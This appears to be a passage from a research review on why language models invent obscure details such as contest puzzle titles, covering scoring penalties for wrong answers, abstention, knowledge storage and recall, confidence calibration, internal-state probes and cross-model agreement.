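Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but Fable gave 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. Which model looks better therefore depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable scores much higher on plain accuracy, but with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score about 2 and Argon about 42.

The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the model learns the answers to questions it used to decline, those questions drop out of the calculation and its wrong answers make up a larger share of what remains. This may explain some of the increase from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranks second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

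Even so, the gap between Gemini 4 and the others is too wide for the formula to explain, and Google's models used to abstain less often. *AA-Omniscience* version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from before October 2026 are not comparable with later ones. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a rate of 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on the older version. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives 15 per cent for Argon and 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the same version. Evidently, a developer can change how often its models guess, and can do so within about a year. It isn't clear from the scores what Google changed, so they support the fourth view without proving that scoring rules were responsible.

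### The cost of abstaining

A model that abstains more often will withhold some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess. Its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 per cent under the same instructions. Its wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent, about ten more for each additional correct one.

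The trade was much better for Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent with the same instruction. Judging by its scores, it had been declining about a third of the questions, so it could have answered roughly a quarter of those correctly. This also supports Li's point that a model's score is only a lower bound on its knowledge when it refuses questions.

The value of those extra answers depends on how they are used. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Someone looking for an old Hackergame puzzle might welcome ten guesses, since a quick search would eliminate the false ones. A lawyer who needs a case to cite in court would be better off with no guesses, so the two need different thresholds for answering.

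Stating the threshold in the question solves this problem in a test, but Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state one. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold and still guess when a question doesn't include one. Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not be enough either. When Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

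### Errors made with confidence

A more serious objection is that a threshold can stop a fabrication only if the model's confidence in it is low. Suppose a model gives an invented title a 90 per cent chance of being right when answers of that kind are right only 2 per cent of the time. With *t* at 0.5, answering is worth 0.8 points by the model's estimate, but it loses 0.96 points on average. Raising *t* to 0.75 would not stop the model from answering.

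Kalai and colleagues' own results show this problem. They gave the four models 75 or 90 per cent of a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. The models generally abstained more as the credit rose, but without the consistency check all four still scored below zero on the equivalent penalty scale, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

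The consistency check would also miss some confident errors. It would probably have caught DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays, because they differed. But GPT-4o gave the same five invented Hackergame puzzles when Li repeated the question, so its lists would have passed.

Penalties during training might work better than an instruction in the question, because they apply to every wrong answer, however confident the model is. A model that repeatedly lost points for inventing the contents of obscure contests could learn to abstain from such questions, even if each invented title initially had a high probability. The low rates of the Gemini 4 models are encouraging, but *AA-Omniscience* doesn't report separately on questions about institutions that a model only partly knows. There, a penalty that only made the model more cautious would also suppress real titles. To remove only the fabrications, training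 would need a signal inside the model that differs between remembered and invented titles.

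## Are the missing details in the model?

On the first view, DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters contain no usable record of Hackergame's puzzle titles. On the second, the titles are in the parameters, but Li's question did not elicit them. The main evidence for the first view is Li's finding that leading models fail most of the questions in the most obscure tier. The main evidence for the second is Calderon and colleagues' finding that leading models store nearly all the facts in WikiProfile. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be correct because the two sets of facts come from different sources.

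### Two kinds of rare fact

Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia for WikiProfile because models had probably encoded its facts, so there would be something to measure even in small models. The high encoding rates therefore come from unusually favourable material and don't estimate how much of the web a model retains.

Even WikiProfile's rare facts may be common in training text. Pan, Lu and colleagues note in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) that developers often sample Wikipedia repeatedly, so a model may train several times on a page that almost nobody reads. Calderon and colleagues accept that page views are an imperfect measure and expect a better one to strengthen their results. A better measure could also reveal a larger gap in storage, which would support the first view.

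Li's questions cover more obscure material, including computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations and whose names may appear on little more than a few papers and a staff page. On average, 7 per cent of the models in Li's analysis recognised a researcher with fewer than 100 citations, compared with 59 per cent for a researcher with at least 10,000. Small models lower both averages.

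Hackergame's titles probably fall somewhere between the two sets of facts, so neither set is a good stand-in for them. The organisers' repositories and the players' write-ups repeat the titles, but model developers have no particular reason to favour those pages as they do Wikipedia.

### What a passage gives away

A model could pass WikiProfile's encoding test by guessing well from the passage it is given. The smallest Gemma 3 model read the same passages and still failed on most of the facts, so the passages can't make most of the answers obvious. But larger models guess better, so some of their success could still come from guessing.

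A model may also store a detail only partly. Suppose a band's bassist could be any of 1,024 people, and the passage narrows the choice to eight. Choosing among 1,024 takes 10 bits and choosing among eight takes 3, so the passage supplies 7 bits and the parameters need to supply only 3. A model that stored only those 3 bits could name the bassist after the passage but not after a short question. Calderon and colleagues would call this a recall failure, but "incomplete storage" would be an equally fair description.

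*The Cost of Compression* (2026) shows how a model that lacks room to store facts can seem to have stored them but failed to recall them. The experiment gave models growing numbers of made-up facts. Each question had ten possible answers, so guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time, and the models were wrong about that often on facts they had never seen. On facts they had seen, error rates started lower but rose as the number of facts grew, and sooner for reworded questions than for direct ones. With a moderate number of facts, a model could therefore answer a direct question but fail a reworded version because it had too much to store.

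In another condition, many questions depended on a smaller number of underlying facts, and the models could handle more questions before errors rose. This may partly explain why models are more accurate on general facts than on details. A model that has learned that Hackergame began in 2014 and runs every year can work out that the 2021 contest was the eighth. It can rarely work out one puzzle title from another, so it has to store nearly all of them separately.

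A control group would show how often models can guess details they never learned. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses invented documents, which a model can't have seen before the experiment. Models learned to reproduce the endings of the documents they trained on, but almost never reproduced the endings of those held back. That test required 50 tokens word for word, which is much harder to guess than one bassist's name. For WikiProfile, a fairer control would be similar passages about real events that happened after a model's training ended. Any facts the model supplied there would be guesses or inferences.

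### What thinking recovers

The two views imply different effects of thinking. If a detail isn't in the parameters, the model can't recall it by thinking, and any improvement has to come from inference or luck. If the detail is there but hard to reach, thinking should help, especially where plain recall is weakest.

WikiProfile's results fit the second prediction. Among the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, thinking raised recall by 26 percentage points for the rarest fifth and by 16 for the most popular fifth. The gap in recall between the two groups shrank from about 25 points to 14.5.

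Li, by contrast, compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking and found that thinking improved the score in only 18. The average gain was 2.3 points, and the changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benefit was largest in the third and fourth tiers, and there was none in the seventh. Li concludes that thinking helps a model retrieve stored knowledge but does not add to it.

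Both studies tested GPT-5. It needed thinking to recall 22 per cent of WikiProfile's facts, but on Li's questions thinking raised its score only from 75.8 to 76.5 per cent, although it had 24 points left to gain.

Differences in method explain some of this contrast:

- Li's figures subtract the answers that thinking spoils from those it rescues, while the 22 per cent counts only the rescues.
- Li gives a refusal zero and suspects that thinking made some models refuse more often. Calderon and colleagues leave refusals out of the grade.
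- Plain GPT-5 ran out of output in the Hackergame test while it was still thinking, so the "without thinking" half of Li's GPT-5 pair may have included some thinking too.

The rarity of the facts probably explains much of the rest. Thinking helps little when a fact is so common that the model recalls it at once, and it can't help the model recall a fact it never stored. The benefit should therefore rise as facts become rarer and then fall. WikiProfile covers only the rise, because even its rarest facts appear in Wikipedia's opening paragraphs. Li's tiers include facts rare enough to show the fall as well.

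The lack of any benefit from thinking in the seventh tier is the best evidence here that some details are missing, but it isn't conclusive. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helps largely by bringing up related facts. A model may know no related facts about an obscure researcher, even if it has a faint trace of the answer. Li also chose the seventh tier from questions that six other models had failed, which would select for both missing facts and facts that are hard to recall.

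DeepSeek V4 Pro's results support the second view. On the sixth tier, which includes subjects as obscure as the Museu da Misericórdia, it scored 16.5 per cent without thinking and 46.4 per cent with it. Some of the increase may come from inference, but a gain of 30 points suggests that the model holds many obscure facts that it can't produce directly. Its invented puzzle titles are therefore weak evidence that it lacked the real ones. Asking it for the titles several times with thinking on, and several times with it off, would be an easy way to learn more.

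### When sources disagree

A model can also recall part of what has been written about a subject and omit the rest. Pan and colleagues built ElephantBench to test this, using 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August.

They looked for the disagreements in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. They kept a question only if independent sources supported each answer and human reviewers approved it. They then tested 32 models without search, with thinking on by default. The table shows results for six of these models.

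| Model | Every account | Some accounts | None, or a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 64.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Kimi K3 scored highest for giving every account. Larger models did much better than smaller ones, but much of the improvement came from giving one account where a smaller model had failed altogether. The share of incomplete answers more than tripled from the smallest Qwen 3.5 model to the largest.

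Thinking raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for GPT-OSS-120B. It raised the scores of Qwen 3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more by 0.7 to 4.4 points, but lowered those of the two smallest. Pan and colleagues infer that thinking can suppress the less common account in small models. But one model lost only seven questions and the other four, which is too few to support that conclusion.

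An incomplete answer doesn't prove that the model's parameters lack the other account. A model could hold both dates for Mother Teresa and give only one because the other is probably wrong. Pan and colleagues describe two cases in which a model gave both accounts with thinking off, so it clearly had both. With thinking on, it treated one as the consensus and dropped the other.

ElephantBench's evidence on exposure is more useful. Pan and colleagues counted the pages that supported each account. An increase of one standard deviation in pages for the less common account went with a 15-point higher rate of complete answers. The same increase for the more common account went with a 10-point lower rate of failures but a 14-point higher rate of incomplete answers. More pages for one account made models more likely to know something about the subject, but didn't help them give the other account.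 This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that a fact needs mentions of its own, however often its subject appears.

The page counts come from a public collection, not the tested models' training text, so the link is only a correlation. Many of the subjects are also much better known than a student hacking contest. Still, the differences between subjects fit the first view. On average, models gave complete answers to 39 per cent of questions about people, organisations and events, but to 12 per cent about government and civic affairs and 6 per cent about consumer products. Pan and colleagues suggest that repeated use of Wikipedia in training favours the first group, while prices and vote counts get less exposure.

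### Counting every mention

Some developers publish all of a model's training text, so researchers can count mentions instead of estimating them from page views or citations. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts the sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a fact, then measures how recall varies with that count. It tests versions of each model saved during training, because a model may answer correctly at one point and wrongly later in training. Like Kandpal and colleagues' document counts, this count can be too high.

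Exact matching errs in the other direction, by missing copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counts identical copies of a sentence in the training text of two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. This misses any copy with a different quotation mark or line break, and the OLMo-2 index leaves out the last stage of pretraining. A count of zero can also mean that the index has failed, so the researchers begin every batch of searches with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", which they know is in the text, and discard the batch if that phrase returns zero.

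The method works for fairly large collections. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes an index of about 6 trillion tokens of training text for OLMo 3 32B. The index took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build and fills 52 terabytes.

### A test on whole lists

Researchers could use an index like that to test the first two views on the kind of detail that models invent. They would choose institutions with complete public lists, such as lists of a contest's puzzles, a small prize's winners or a journal's articles. For each item, they would count the mentions in the training text that connect it to the institution, including those that use alternative spellings or translations.

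They would then test the model on every item in three ways: after a passage from its training text cut off just before the item, after a plain question, and after the same question with thinking. Each test should have the same number of attempts and the same pass mark, which would avoid the lopsided comparison in WikiProfile. For items with only a few mentions, the results would point in different directions:

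| After the passage | Plain question | With thinking | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model did not store the item |
| Passes | Fails | Passes | The model stored the item but could not recall it directly |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | The model stored a faint trace, or guessed from the passage |

Items that the training text never mentions would serve as the control. The researchers could use the model's success rate on these items to measure how often it can guess or infer an item, and adjust the other results to account for that.

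A real institution's most-mentioned items may also be the easiest to remember, which makes the effect of repetition hard to isolate. Researchers could avoid this problem by adding write-ups of several invented contests to the training text, with some titles appearing once and others 10 or 100 times. If they assigned titles to these groups at random, any difference in storage or recall would come from the number of mentions.

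Even a clear result might not apply to the largest models. OLMo 3 32B has one fiftieth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters, and in WikiProfile smaller models failed to encode many facts that larger ones encoded. But anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run part of the test by giving it the start of a real list of Hackergame puzzles, cut off just before a title that is a pun. If the model produced the pun, the title would almost certainly be in its parameters. If it wrote "classical cryptography" instead, the title could be missing, or the model could need a different passage to recall it.

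## Can a model tell an invented detail from a remembered one?

DeepSeek V4 Pro listed "classical cryptography" as a Hackergame puzzle without indicating that the title was a guess. On the third view, the model had a signal that the contest's name was familiar but no usable signal about the title. On the fourth, it may have had a usable signal about the title and guessed anyway because training had rewarded guesses. Better scoring could remove invented titles while keeping real ones only if the model has a usable signal about the titles.

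Researchers have looked for a signal in the confidence that models state, in the agreement among repeated answers, and in the models' internal states.

### Stated confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two kinds of self-assessment. For P(True), a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question before proposing an answer. Both gave encouraging results, although P(IK) was less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

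Only P(True) concerns a particular detail. A model could have a high P(IK) for a question about Hackergame's puzzles because the name is familiar, but a low P(True) for the answer "classical cryptography".

Current models vary in how well they state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) gave 15 leading models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unknowable, and asked for a confidence with each answer. It used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a wrong answer scores 0.81 if given with 90 per cent confidence but 0.09 if given with 30 per cent. Several models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the true odds. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. None of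 the question types resembles a request for puzzle titles, so the ranking may not apply to that task.

When researchers simply ask small models how confident they are, the answers are close to useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right.

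Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model was overconfident in 88.5 per cent of its wrong answers to factual questions. Asking it to evaluate its own answers cut that to 39.7 per cent, and training it to state its confidence accurately cut it to 3.2 per cent. Self-evaluation barely changed the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.357 to 0.340, but training reduced it to 0.036.

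These figures are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they look. The trained model answered 27.4 per cent of the questions correctly. If it had stated 27 per cent confidence in every answer, the gap would have been almost zero, but nobody could have used those confidences to find the errors. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports a similar improvement without changing the model. It cut the gap from 0.618 to 0.029 on one set of factual questions by replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy of answers with that stated confidence on other questions. This conversion never ranks a less confident answer above a more confident one, so it does not make right answers easier to separate from wrong ones.

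Confidence can separate remembered titles from invented ones only if it is higher for the remembered ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that P(True) ranks correct answers well in conversations, though it barely changes when the user asks the question again. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that models represent calibration and stated confidence in directions at right angles to each other. A model may therefore have a signal that isn't reflected in its wording or the number it states, which would favour the fourth view.

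### Asking who wrote the book

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked each of six models for five references on each of 200 computer science topics and checked the titles with a search engine. GPT-4 invented 46.8 per cent of its titles, the lowest share of the six. They then borrowed a technique from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. In three new sessions, they asked the same model who had written each work and measured how much the lists of authors overlapped. For comparison, they also asked it ten times whether the work existed.

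Each method's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen real title higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method would give 1. For GPT-4, asking for the authors gave 0.878 and the best direct question gave 0.887. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, asking for the authors worked better than the direct questions. So asking a model a second question could often help show that it had invented a reference.

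The method failed when an invented title resembled a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and credited it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also reject a real title if the model has stored the title but not the authors.

For a puzzle, the second question could be how to solve it. A model that remembers Cyber Tic-Tac-Toe might describe the illegal move onto an occupied square, which the title doesn't suggest. But a model could describe an invented puzzle called "Reverse Engineering" in much the same way every time, because the title suggests the contents.

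### One question in five sessions

Suppose someone asks a model for five puzzle titles from the 2023 contest, in five separate sessions so that no answer can influence the next. *HalluScan* (2026) scores such a test by comparing each pair of answers:

agreement = claims in both answers / claims in either answer.

It averages the agreement over all ten pairs and subtracts the average from 1, so a high score is a warning of fabrication.

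If a model knows 25 real titles and picks five at random each time, two of its lists will share one title on average. That gives an average agreement of about 0.12 and a score of about 0.88, so the test would flag the model even though every title is real. A model that repeated the same five invented titles, as GPT-4o did, would have an agreement of 1 and a score of 0, and would pass.

Questions with a single right answer avoid this problem. If someone asks which classroom hosted the lecture before the 2015 contest and gets five different rooms, at least four of them are wrong. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a rule for such questions, which is to keep the model's first answer if at least half of the extra answers support it, and otherwise to abstain.

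| Result of the five sessions | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Five different classrooms | At least four are wrong, and the model probably doesn't know |
| Five different lists of titles | The model may be inventing titles, or choosing from many real ones |
| "Reverse Engineering" every time | The model strongly favours this title, which may be a stable guess |
| "Grandma's Bedtime flag Story" every time | The model has probably stored the title, because it is so hard to guess |

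Repetition measures how strongly a model favours an answer. A model that gives a title in 55 per cent of sessions would give it in all five only about one time in twenty, so five out of five suggests a higher rate. Repetition can't show whether the preference comes from the contest's own pages or from hacking contests in general. The last two rows of the table differ only in how guessable a person judges the titles to be.

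A model that recalls a real title weakly might produce it in only one of five sessions. Discarding every title that doesn't repeat would therefore remove some of the details that are hardest to get from a model.

Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that methods for detecting fabrications measure consistency rather than correctness. They also found that changing the prompt produced more than 50 per cent inconsistency on benchmarks such as Med-HALT. Five sessions with identical wording can therefore make an answer look more stable than it is.

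### Knowing where a list ends

Asking for the complete list would stop a well-informed model from choosing different titles each time, but it would also test the model's self-knowledge. After each title, the model has to add another or stop. Suppose it remembers ten of a year's 25 puzzles. Its general knowledge of the contest favours a list of about 25, but every title after the tenth would be a guess. To stop at ten, the model needs some sign that it has run out of titles it remembers, which no fact about the contest can provide.

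In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment. They trained small models on the diaries of invented people, each with one to eight entries, and presented every entry as a separate document. For 90 per cent of the people, training also included a request to recall all of that person's entries, with the correct response. The researchers then made the same request about the remaining people, whose entries the models had seen only separately. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, with no extra entries or mistakes.

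The smallest models gave a seemingly random number of entries, sometimes leaving out real ones and sometimes inventing extra ones. Larger models usually gave the right number if the training set was big enough. After training on 32,000 diaries, an OPT model with 125 million parameters answered 91.9 per cent of the requests perfectly, while a Pythia model with 70 million answered 21.6 per cent perfectly. Requests about people with eight entries were no harder than requests about people with one.

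The models did better when the researchers put all of a person's entries into one document. By the same logic, a model should list a contest's puzzles more accurately if they all appear on one page than if they are scattered across many write-ups.

Prato and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that sufficiently large models know how much they know. But their models had seen every entry, so the number a person wrote always equalled the number the model had seen. A model could pass by learning how many entries each diary contained. A stricter test would be to tell the model that Tom wrote eight entries, show it only five, and ask for every entry it remembers. A model that relied on the stated total would invent three.

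Prato and colleagues also trained their models specifically to produce complete lists, and they acknowledge that the ability may not extend to subjects learned in ordinary pretraining. Li's Hackergame prompt can't show whether it does, because Li asked for specific puzzles rather than every title the model knew.

### Signals in the model's state

A classifier trained on a model's internal state might find a signal that doesn't appear in the model's words. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier applied to the state at the exact words of the answer detected errors better than existing methods, but the signal did not generalise from one kind of skill to another.

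Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that these classifiers mostly detect whether a model is drawing on stored associations with the subject, true or not. For example, training text often mentions Barack Obama near "Chicago", which can lead a model to state wrongly that he was born there. If a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston states that she was born in Portland, the answer has no such link to her name.

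To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B unfinished sentences about 12,293 facts from Wikidata. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. The table gives the AUC for telling each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B.

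| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the final state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probability of the answer was excellent for detecting unassociated errors but useless for associated ones. Checks based on repeated answers also worked poorly on associated errors, which made up 16 per cent of Llama's errors overall but about 29 per cent of those on the most popular subjects.

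Part of this contrast comes from the definition of associated errors, which depend on the subject's name about as strongly as correct answers do. The contrast still has serious practical consequences. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82 per cent of new questions of that type. It also refused 28 per cent of questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5 per cent of those it had answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish between these two groups. Training it instead on questions that had led to associated errors raised its refusal rate for such questions to only 33 per cent.

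If this applies to Hackergame, DeepSeek V4 Pro's stock titles should be relatively easy to detect, since "classical cryptography" would suit any hacking contest and has little to do with the name "Hackergame". Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparently invented "planet" title probably drew on real titles from the same contest, which would make it much harder to detect. Nobody has run the test on these models, so both predictions are guesses.

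A classifier can also seem to measure self-knowledge when it has only learned which questions are hard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) controlled for this by training other classifiers only on features of the question, such as its words, length and topic. For Qwen3 1.7B, using the model's state improved predictions of a correct answer by just 2.4 percentage points over the best of these classifiers. On obscure questions alone, using the model's state made predictions 2.5 points worse.

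The state was more useful for predicting whether Qwen3 would refuse or fabricate, with an advantage of 7.4 points. But Qwen3's refusals had little to do with what it knew. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. It refused none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got more than half wrong.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B were very different. On balanced samples from two other question sets, using the model's internal state improved predictions of whether its answer was correct by 21 to 25 points. Most of that advantage remained when Kazei applied a classifier trained on one question set to another. Meta's post-training for the Llama 3 family included teaching models to refuse questions they had answered confidently but wrongly. The published reports on the other two model families in the study describe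 nothing similar. This suggests that training can create or strengthen a signal about correctness, but a comparison of three models can't establish the cause.

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used a different control, a second model that read the same questions. They tried to predict from its state whether the first model would answer correctly. On complete question sets, this usually worked about as well as using the first model's own state, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions. Where the models differed, predictions from a model's own state were about 5 per cent better on factual questions and no better in mathematics. A model's state therefore seems to contain some information specific to its own recall, but much of what classifiers find is information about the question.

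A model's outputs alone may contain most of the usable signal for detecting invented entries. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested whether adding the model's internal state improved predictions of whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. It raised the AUC by only 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model, because the other signals already predicted this almost perfectly. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.0289 and 0.0596 respectively.

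### When two models agree

Someone who doubts a puzzle title could ask another developer's model the same question. A matching answer is less reassuring the more often models give the same false answer.

Li measured this with the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers. For each pair of models, hallucination similarity is

questions on which both gave the same wrong answer / questions that both answered wrongly.

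Refusals don't count as wrong answers here. Among pairs of models from different developers with at least ten shared failures, the median rate of giving the same wrong answer was zero and the mean was 2 per cent. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which Li believes share the same parameters, gave the same wrong answer 56 per cent of the time.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, seem to have found the opposite. They had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and mark one option as correct. Other models chose the marked option 54 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. When the question-writing model first wrote a paragraph about the concept, the figure rose to 86 per cent, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph.

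| | Li | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Real but obscure | Invented by a model |
| Form of answer | Open | One of four options |
| What counts as a match | The same wrong answer from both models | The option that the writer marked |
| Matches expected by chance | Very few | 25 per cent |

Supplying options makes agreement much easier, because a model only has to find one of them more plausible than the other three. The wording also gave clues, as the marked option was usually the longest when the writer had composed a paragraph first. The researchers guessed the marked option in 35 per cent of the ordinary questions and 55 per cent of those based on a paragraph. The models did much better, and some similarity remained when Zhou and colleagues removed the options for four GPT models. They gave half marks for matching an option that the writer had marked as wrong, so the scores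 can't show how often two models wrote the same thing.

The findings are therefore compatible. Models may rate plausibility similarly and still rarely produce the same wrong founding year. Puzzle titles probably fall in between, since some stock phrases are much more likely than others. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro both invented generic titles, though the ones Li quotes don't match.

Agreement between two models can be misleading for very obscure details, even if they rarely make the same error. Suppose two models always answer, succeed independently and give the same wrong answer on 2 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. If each is right 30 per cent of the time, both are right on 9 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1 per cent, so a matching answer is right about 90 per cent of the time. If each is right only 5 per cent of the time, a matching answer is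 right about 12 per cent of the time. Real models tend to succeed on the same questions, which would make a matching answer more likely to be right in both cases.

Models from different developers may also not err independently. Li found that Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36 to 50 per cent of its errors with several other developers' models, perhaps because Baidu had trained it on text that other models generated. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared eight wrong answers out of 21, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

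To find out which result applies to puzzle titles, researchers could ask the same models about real and invented contests, once with four options and once without. If the models agreed on false titles only when given options, the format would explain most of the difference. If they also wrote the same false titles without options, Li's low rate would hold only for details with many equally plausible values, such as years.

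### Separating the third view from the fourth

Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini offer some support for the fourth view. When the model could decline questions on SimpleQA, about 43 per cent of the answers it gave were right. Telling it to guess instead produced additional answers, of which only about 9 per cent were right, assuming that its original answers stayed the same. The pattern of which questions it declined therefore carried some information about which ones it could answer correctly.

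The way OpenAI's models use such information has also changed greatly. On Li's three hardest tiers, when GPT-4.1 didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 98 or 99 per cent of the time. The two smallest GPT-5 models gave a wrong answer in only 3 or 4 per cent of such cases and declined to answer in the rest.

Neither result shows that a model can tell a real Hackergame title from an invented one. The questions cover many subjects, so a model could decline the right ones by responding to unfamiliar names, as the third view holds. A decisive experiment would keep the contest's name constant. Researchers would collect real and invented titles that a model had produced for the same contest, then test whether a classifier could separate them better using the model's internal state than using the titles' wording or another model's state. They would train the classifier on other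 contests so that it couldn't just learn this contest's titles.

If the model's own state had no advantage, the third view would better explain these fabrications. If it had a clear advantage, researchers could train the model with a penalty for false titles. If the model then invented fewer titles but still gave almost as many real ones, that would show it had learned to use the signal, as the fourth view predicts.

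## How far a correct general fact vouches for the details

If a model correctly says that Hackergame began in 2014, that is a good reason to trust its list of puzzle titles only if models that don't know the titles usually get the year wrong too. A user may be tempted to check only the year because that takes a few seconds, while checking the titles takes much longer, especially for someone who can't read Chinese.

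### Ten references on each of 24 topics

Scholarly references are convenient details to study because databases list most of the real ones. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten references from memory on each of 24 topics. The topics came in six groups, each running from broad to narrow. One group went from education to girls' education, then school dropout, then preventing dropout in rural areas. The scholarly database OpenAlex had 5.9 million works on education and 32 on preventing dropout in rural areas. The researchers used these counts as a stand-in for how much training text covers each topic.

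The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each one in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and publishers' registries, then compared the title, authors, year, journal and identifier with the records. It added points for each field that matched, subtracted points for each field that the records contradicted, and gave none for fields it couldn't confirm. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year, and no identifier, would score 0.6. Kimi K2, one of the 38 models, scored each reference's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0. The reference's quality is the product of the two scores.

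Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. To limit the conflict, the other four researchers tested the service against human ratings of 288 references, excluding Smith's ratings. SourceVerify's results matched 94.4 per cent of the ratings. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper whose reference contained an error. It never passed a fabricated paper, so its mistakes make the models look slightly worse than they are. Smith's interest seems unlikely to have produced a difference between broad and narrow topics.

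### A formula for size and obscurity

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to 16 models that use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19).

*P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters and a topic with 1.2 million works, the sum in brackets is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, which gives a quality of 0.81. The table applies the formula to three model sizes and three of the topics.

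| Topic | Works | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,200,000 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Rural electrification | 9,400 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Preventing school dropout in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

By this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on a topic. This agrees with Li's finding that a model's size limits how obscure a fact it can recall.

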